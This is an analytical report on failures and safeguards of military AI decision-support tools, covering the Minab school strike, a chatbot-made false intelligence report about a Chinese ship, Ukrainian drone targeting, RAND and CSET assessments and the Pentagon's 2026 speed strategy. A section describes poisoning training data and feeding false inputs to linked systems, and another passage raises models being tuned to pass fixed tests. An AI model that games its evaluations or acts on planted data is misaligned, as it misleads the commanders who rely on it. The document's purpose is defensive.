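Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it does not show how many bad targets the tools miss. A simpler safeguard, which would not need a learned model, would be to display the date when somebody last confirmed a building's use and to require a recent image if that date was years ago.

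The official response has been slow. The Trump administration first tried to blame Iranian forces, according to Zee News. In March, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon was still investigating, and Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played a role. More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings, according to the Associated Press (2026). In October a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. Other officials said it had been nearly complete for months, and sources said senior officials wanted to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

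### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an analyst had produced it with a chatbot, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article that relies on four anonymous sources.

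Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* relays an account of an analyst at a special operations command who asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's cargo list. The intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

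Nobody has publicly described any check on the finding before the report went out. It is unclear whether the analyst knew about the chatbot's error, according to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*. Commanders treated the report as accurate. Military aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that AI had produced its contents and got the cargo wrong, and they stopped the operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The reason for the closer examination is not public.

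CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, according to the Romanian outlet Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Some later accounts are more specific than CNN's. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* describes the supposed components as bound for Iran, but CNN did not say where the ship was going, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

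The standard format probably made the error harder to notice, because officers trust such reports and expect an analyst to have weighed the evidence. The experiments on trust had not tested errors presented this way. The incident suggests that such errors can pass through much of a headquarters, but one case is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

One of CNN's sources said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and several said young analysts were especially likely to trust the tools too readily. Experts also told CNN the government has no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. A basic rule could require analysts to mark any conclusion a model had drawn and attach the original evidence, which a second person would have to read before forces acted. This would slow every report down, so it makes most sense for claims that could lead to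 fighting.

The late check worked only because boarding a ship takes time to organise. A false report about a missile target might leave no time for a second check if the missile is already on its launcher.

### Changing conditions in Ukraine

The error at Minab came from a record that had been wrong for years, but in Ukraine, information about a weapon's performance can go out of date within weeks. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite navigation, hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, the rate was 6%. The average number of shells needed for each hit rose from about 1.4 to 17.

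Excalibur does not use machine learning, so its decline measures only how fast the enemy adapted. But jamming is also a main reason drone makers turned to computer vision for the last part of an attack. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that this guidance had raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. If those figures are typical, machine learning was degraded by changing conditions but also helped drones cope with them.

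In these attacks, a pilot usually picks the target and the software only has to keep the drone following it. Finding a target without a pilot's help is harder. In March 2026, a Ukrainian drone maker told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of camouflaged targets. This is one manufacturer's estimate and not the result of a controlled test, but it is consistent with the radar experiments, in which recognition got much worse when vehicles appeared in unfamiliar scenes.

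Ukraine has no general shortage of images. Reuters reported in December 2024 that the Ukrainian system OCHI had collected 2 million hours of drone video since 2022. This largely refutes the claim that wars supply too little data on common vehicles seen from drones, although people still have to label the useful parts.

Even a huge archive lacks examples of what the enemy has changed since it was recorded. In 2024 Russian crews began covering tanks with large metal sheds to protect them from drones. A model trained on video from 2022 would have had few examples of such tanks in its training data. Both sides also began using more drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. These drones need no radio link, so radio detectors will miss them, and retraining the detectors on more radio recordings won't help. Defenders need another kind of sensor, such as a camera, radar or microphone.

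Bondar describes Ukrainian developers training small models on small, specialised datasets. These models can run on cheap chips aboard a drone and are quicker to retrain than large ones. Quick retraining matters because units must use an outdated model until the update reaches them. If the enemy made an important change every six weeks, and developers needed two weeks to collect and label examples, retrain the model and install it, units would be using an outdated model a third of the time.

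Those intervals are only an illustration. Ukraine does not appear to have published a recognition model's accuracy before and after a change in Russian tactics, or after the update that followed. The war is good evidence that conditions change fast, but the malware datasets are a better source on how quickly a model decays.

### False data in linked systems

None of the public accounts of the school or the ship suggests that an enemy had tampered with the data, but an enemy could try to cause similar errors on purpose. Homeland Security Newswire points out that decision-support systems generally work better with more data, which encourages armed forces to mix their own intelligence with commercial and public sources. Each added source gives an opponent another place to plant false information, and AI makes forged documents and synthetic images easy to produce.

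An opponent who corrupts training data may give a model an error that lasts until engineers find the bad examples and retrain it. Feeding false information to a finished model is often simpler. For example, a ship that broadcasts a false position can mislead tracking software that is working as designed. An opponent can do this without knowing the software's internals, whereas the simulated attacks on the TigerClaw commanders assumed full knowledge of the agent's neural network.

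Links between systems can make one false item seem to come from several sources. Suppose the false position appears on a shared map, a language model includes it in a daily summary, and an analyst quotes the summary in a report. Software that later searches for evidence about the ship will find that all three agree. An officer may take this as confirmation from three sources, though it all comes from one signal. The summary and the report may stay wrong even after somebody corrects the map. The 2019 note about Minab had the opposite problem, because it was correct but never reached the database that mattered.

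The usual remedy is to record where each piece of information came from, so that staff count copies only once and can correct everything based on the original. Staff can also check an important claim against a source based on different data, such as a photograph of the place where the ship is supposed to be. Secrecy makes both remedies harder, because agencies often hide the origin of intercepted signals to protect their methods, and an analyst may not be able to tell whether two secret reports come from the same intercept.

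Homeland Security Newswire also warns that corrupted data may do damage the attacker did not intend. Someone who wants only to fool a targeting system could cause economic losses, harm civilians or escalate a conflict.

### What outsiders cannot count

The school was one known wrong target among more than 1,000 on the first day, which gives an error rate of at least about 0.1%. The strike became known because it killed so many children in a place that journalists could identify from satellite images and video. A missile that hit an empty warehouse by mistake might never make the news. The public evidence cannot rule out an error rate of either 0.1% or 1% over the whole campaign, which would mean 13 or 130 wrong targets respectively.

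The ship incident has the same difficulty. More than 1.3 million people used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal in its first five months and entered tens of millions of prompts, according to TechRadar. If one prompt in a million led to a serious false report, there would have been dozens of such reports. This calculation is only illustrative, because the analyst may not have used that portal and most prompts probably concern routine office work. But it shows that a very low error rate could still produce many incidents, so a handful of incidents does not prove that the tools are usually wrong.

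Most of the missing numbers are unavailable because of secrecy. Nieberg and Slayton (2026), citing a report by the Pentagon's inspector general, write in *The Pentagon classified the mission statement for Operation Epic Fury* that even the goals of the Iran campaign are classified. Reporters therefore depend on people with something at stake. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, promoted the war as the first large operation of its kind to be driven by AI, in remarks replayed by Democracy Now!. The company also denies that its software was at fault at Minab. Officials who championed the software have a reason to blame any officer who approved the target, who in turn has a reason to blame the software.

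The number of news reports is misleading too. Most detailed accounts of the Minab investigation repeat Bloomberg's, and most of those about the ship repeat CNN's, so their agreement adds no more confirmation than the copied ship position would.

Even with full access to the records, investigators might not be able to tell how much AI contributed. In 1999, long before Maven, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location for it, and the databases that should have been used to catch the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. People working without AI made an error much like the one at Minab. Maven may have changed how many targets staff could approve before anyone had time to notice such an error. Investigators could test this by giving experienced reviewers old target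 files with known mistakes, some with Maven and some without, and varying the time allowed for each file.

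## Expert assessments and the safeguards they recommend

An inquiry comes too late for the people an error has harmed, so armed forces also need to judge beforehand which tasks a system suits. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues at RAND (2021) proposed a method for the US Air Force. They rated tasks on ten sources of difficulty and AI systems on eight capabilities, then compared the two sets of ratings.

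### Ten games and ten command tasks

The difficulty ratings run from 0 (absent) to 4 (present to a large extent). Walsh and colleagues applied them to ten games and test problems, including chess and poker, and to ten command tasks, including the retargeting of nuclear weapons. These are the ratings for one game and two command tasks:

| Source of difficulty | *StarCraft II* | Allocating aircraft | Assessing the enemy |
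|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pace | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Changes that make old lessons outdated | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Many possible situations and actions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Parts that planners cannot solve separately | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Little data | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Clutter, noise or concealment | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Unpredictable results of actions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unclear goals | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Missing information | 2 | 2 | 3 |
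| High stakes | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Across the ten games, 30% of the ratings were above 0, compared with 93% for the command tasks. *StarCraft II*, the basis of the TigerClaw experiments, scored 0 for outdated lessons, scarce data, unclear goals and high stakes, so an agent can win at it without facing much of what makes command hard.

The ratings are judgments, and Walsh and colleagues had only one officer rate each command task. An officer might be reluctant to rate any part of the job 0. But even without the ratings of 1, the figures are 28% for games and 70% for command tasks, so a few generous ratings cannot explain the gap.

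### Matching a system to a task

Two of the eight capabilities concern how much computing power and data a system needs. Soundness means that the system never gives an invalid answer, and optimality means that it finds the best one. Robustness is the ability to cope with the unexpected, or at least to fail gracefully. The others are learning, explainability and "assuredness", which means that experts can verify that the system works as intended.

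Walsh and colleagues then asked a panel of AI experts how important each capability was for each difficulty. Forty-nine people took part, and 25 completed the final round. They rated 36 of the 80 combinations extremely important. Robustness was essential for nine of the ten difficulties and assuredness for seven, but optimality was essential only for high stakes.

RAND staff also rated ten AI systems on the same 0-to-4 scale. The four learning systems averaged 0.8 for robustness and 0 for assuredness, while the six that do not learn averaged 2.0 and 3.3. The learning systems were therefore weak in the two capabilities the panel wanted most often.

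The final step combines the ratings into one score:

match = sum of (difficulty rating × capability rating) over the 36 essential combinations

For example, chess is rated 3 for pace, and an older search method called alpha-beta pruning is rated 4 for soundness, so that combination adds 12 points. In total, alpha-beta pruning scores 85 for chess. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, scores only 33, although it is the better player.

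That ranking makes more sense for a decision that could kill people than for a chess tournament, because engineers can check the older program's rules and follow its reasoning. However, adding up the points lets a high explainability rating offset a complete lack of robustness. A buyer could avoid this by setting a minimum score for each essential capability.

### Allocating aircraft and judging intentions

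The same ratings show how two headquarters tasks differ. One is matching aircraft to targets for a set period. The other is the Army's "intelligence preparation of the battlefield", which includes working out what the enemy is likely to do.

One can measure how much a task calls for a capability by adding up the ratings of the difficulties for which the panel considered that capability essential. For allocating aircraft, the totals are 16 for robustness and 11 for learning. For assessing the enemy, they are 21 and 17. Assessing the enemy therefore calls for much more learning, but it also calls for more robustness, and none of RAND's four learning systems scored above 2 for robustness.

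Allocating aircraft is a better first use of machine learning than judging an enemy's intentions. Planners begin with a ranked list of targets, so software can score a plan by adding up the value of the missions it completes. Designers can create thousands of practice problems, and staff can check fuel and range before anyone takes off. Judgments about intentions can't be scored this way, because the enemy hides the evidence and the right answer may never be known.

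An air force might not need machine learning to allocate aircraft. Walsh and colleagues scored two methods that do not learn: a simple rule that assigns aircraft to the most important missions first until none are left, and a mathematical optimisation program. The program finds better plans, but the rule scored higher (199 to 176) because it is faster and easier to explain.

### Later RAND studies

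According to Steier and colleagues, the Air Force also asked RAND to consider what AI cannot do. The resulting series covers cybersecurity, maintenance, mission planning and wargames. In the first two, outdated or fragmented data limited the models.

In the mission-planning volume, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) compared AI with standard optimisation at planning a route into defended airspace. AI typically did worse, which is unsurprising because optimisation is designed for well-defined problems. But optimisation solves a fixed problem, and a new missile battery may appear after take-off. Scholl and colleagues therefore recommend reinforcement learning mainly for quick reactions. Software could suggest a new route within seconds, giving operators time to work out a better one by their usual methods.

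*Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024) examines larger command decisions. The researchers concluded that larger tasks need more data, and that all but narrow uses may need more than the Pentagon can supply. People are also likely to distrust a system that handles a process too large for them to evaluate. The researchers found remedies for individual problems but none that solved them all, and they advised starting with small applications.

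The wargames volume covers the limits of AI in wargaming and the investments that might make it more useful. Language models have since begun to do some of the writing in wargames. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, describes a game in which AI helped staff build detailed responses to students' moves. The faculty judged it a success, but writing a believable response is easier than knowing what a real enemy would have done. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thinks some uses of AI in wargames are ready now, while others need much more research before they can improve a game without distorting it.

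### Which judgments have aged

Of RAND's concerns, the one about data is now the most outdated. None of the ten systems it rated in 2021 was a large language model. DASH 3 and ARC-AGI-3 showed that newer systems can handle some unfamiliar tasks with very little data. "Data-hungry" still fairly describes a radar-image recogniser or an agent trained by reinforcement learning, but no longer AI in general.

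The low ratings for explainability also look out of date, since a language model can generate explanations of its outputs in plain words. But those explanations may be wrong or incomplete, so they do little to improve assuredness.

Some of the data shortage came from poor record-keeping rather than technology. Walsh and colleagues noted that staffs did not routinely record the results of the Army's planning process or put them in a standard form. Doing both would fix this part of the shortage, whichever model the Army uses.

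Other limits come from the task itself. A better model cannot stop an enemy from hiding its forces or settle what a commander should value. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, warns against relying too heavily on numbers when using systems such as COA-GPT, and cites the "body count" of the Vietnam War, when US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara tracked progress by counting enemy dead. A planning model given a similar goal could score very well even if its plans were losing the war.

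Optimisation will also remain useful for fixed problems with clear goals, because it can find the best possible answer, which no model can improve on. But armed forces can combine methods, as Walsh and colleagues recommended in 2021. A language model could interpret the commander's order, an optimisation program could allocate the aircraft, and staff could check the model's interpretation.

### Limits on use and tests in bad conditions

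*AI for Military Decision-Making*, a report by Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes safeguards that do not depend on a better model. It recommends that commanders decide when, where and for what purpose units may use a decision-support system, and that they prepare units to change its settings as conditions and the acceptable level of risk change.

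Such limits reduce the harm from distribution shift. For example, limiting Patriot's rules in 2003 to the missiles Iraq might possess could have prevented the shootdown of the British jet. But a unit may have to switch off a useful tool when conditions change, which is often when the unit is busiest. The safeguard also fails if nobody notices the change.

Commanders need test results to set sensible limits. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, recommends testing AI against battlefield conditions that were absent from its training. Such tests can expose brittleness before an enemy does. The experiments with new radar scenes and lost satellite navigation are good evidence that these tests find faults, which must then be repaired.

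Testing is slow when people have to take part. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, so testing ten kinds of degradation separately would take 2,990. A simulator could run that many overnight, much faster than a headquarters staff could. Testers might therefore use simulation to find the worst conditions, then run trials with people only in those.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon lead its own tests instead of depending on suppliers, continue them after purchase, and measure how well people and AI perform together. The published DASH results do not include this last measure. Walsh and colleagues would also ask whether the software improves the mission's results and whether forces can keep it running in the field.

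### Qualifying operators and certifying units

Probasco and colleagues recommend thorough training in what a system can and cannot do, with examinations for people who use it in lethal operations. The main aim is to reduce automation bias. The West Point results are encouraging but do not show that training caused the difference. No study described here has tested whether passing an examination makes an officer better at catching a machine's mistakes.

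Limiting the examinations to lethal operations saves staff time. The Pentagon's chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, is meant for three million people, and a one-hour examination for all of them would take about 1,500 working years. But that limit might have exempted the analyst whose false intelligence report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. A better rule might be based on both the user's job and what others could do with the output.

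A unit can use a system badly even when its individual operators are qualified. CSET also recommends certifying whole units regularly and sharing their performance figures with data scientists and testers. Repeated certification can catch problems that arise after a system's first test, for example when the enemy changes its methods or the model is updated. The ageing malware detectors show why one test is not enough, but repeated certification could still miss such problems if the inspections are based on last year's threats.

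If certification took a week and a unit had to repeat it with every monthly model update, the unit would spend almost a quarter of its time on it. It would take less time to test each new version on a fixed set of past cases, and require full certification only when the results or the unit's tasks had changed substantially. The set would also need new cases, or developers might tune the model to pass the old ones.

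### Reporting errors and working without the system

Probasco and colleagues also recommend that each unit have a Responsible AI officer. This officer would teach others about the system, pass on new information, and document its flaws and users' mistakes. They base the role on the safety programme that armed forces already use for accidents and other mishaps.

An officer responsible for following up reports might have acted on the analyst's 2019 note about the school at Minab, but would have needed the authority to get the main target database corrected. The position would also need protection from cuts like those made to Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm.

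Incident records can help engineers and operators correct specific faults. The British inquiry into the Patriot shootdown, for example, identified several fixable faults. But that was a full investigation after deaths, and routine reports of smaller errors may be less thorough. People will also hide mistakes if reporting them could end their careers.

An error log needs to include how many times people used the system. Five errors in 50 uses would be alarming, but five in 50,000 might be acceptable for routine work. Without that total, a unit that reports its errors honestly may look worse than one that reports none.

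Staff also need practice in working without the system, because jamming is likely and because, as Pfaff fears, planners' skills may fade. Organisers could remove the software halfway through an exercise and measure how long the staff take to produce a sound plan. This would leave less time for learning the software, and nobody has yet shown how much practice is enough, but it would at least show commanders whether their staff can still plan without it.

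### The Pentagon's strategy for speed

Most of these safeguards take time, and the Pentagon's current policy treats delay as a danger. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told the department's AI office to arrange for forces to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release.

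This requires the AI office to make it possible for units to adopt every new model within a month, but does not require every unit to do so. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, notes that enabling adoption this quickly also becomes a primary criterion for future purchases. A supplier that wants longer for testing could therefore lose business.

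Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not in statute. These include many of the department's safeguards, which are internal rules, but not testing required by law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth has said such barriers, including those in testing, are "now treated as operational risks".

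Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, told WashingtonExec (2026) that 30 days was an extraordinary pace for a department that had spent years building its testing system. She also pointed out that the strategy creates the power to waive rules without mentioning any compensating controls. A board could, for instance, allow early use on the condition that a person checks every output until testing is complete.

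The strategy's funding rules could also weaken safeguards. The department will base future funding mainly on how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. If usage is easier to measure than mission effects, managers may reward heavy reliance instead of good judgment, since even the false report about the Chinese ship would have counted as use.

The department will also review the funding of exercises that do not meaningfully include AI, so a commander who wants to practise without it may worry about losing funding. Switching the AI off partway through an exercise would probably meet the rule and still test the staff's own skills.

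The strategy does allow for evaluation, calling for continuous field experiments, operator feedback within days, and criteria for "robust experimentation". The services have begun to follow it. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, issued under the Pentagon's, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink instructs every leader to dismantle barriers. The Pentagon's seven leading AI projects, one of which covers battle management and decision support, had until July 2026 to give their first demonstrations.

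### The costs of delay and haste

Hegseth's argument for speed has merit. Russian jamming made Excalibur shells nearly useless within six weeks, so a testing process that takes three months could approve a countermeasure after the enemy had defeated it. Computer vision has reportedly helped Ukrainian drones get past jamming, and each week without it would have meant fewer successful attacks. Updates can also make a system safer. Delaying the Maven tools that flag inconsistent intelligence would leave staff without a check that might have exposed the error at Minab.

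Suppose a new model would save two lives a month and testing takes three months. Waiting for the tests would mean six more deaths. If there is a 5% chance that the model has a fault that would kill 100 people, and testing would catch it, skipping the tests would cause five deaths on average. At 10%, it would cause ten. The better choice depends on how likely a serious fault is, which is hard to estimate without testing.

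The usual reply to Hegseth is that users will abandon systems that fail them. Research offers some support, since people trust a system less after seeing it fail. The Atlantic Council recommends military education that gives users "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt", but users have little basis for confidence in a system that nobody has tested. West Point cadets also considered how thoroughly their adviser had supposedly been tested, so if the Pentagon skips tests, officers lose information they would use.

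Misplaced trust may be more dangerous than lost trust, because an officer who stops using a bad system also stops following its advice. At Minab, some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, which it did not do. A short test record showing which checks the software performed and which people had to do could have corrected that belief without delaying the software.

A 30-day target leaves time for some tests. Simulated trials may take hours, each DASH trial takes two weeks, and forces can keep using the previous model while they evaluate the new one. The department could release a model almost immediately for summarising public documents but withhold it from targeting until it had passed tests with operators and degraded data. This fits Bunch and colleagues' advice to start with narrow uses. The decision is harder when a military need is urgent and no older system works.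 A commander may then reasonably accept an untested tool, provided its users know it is untested.
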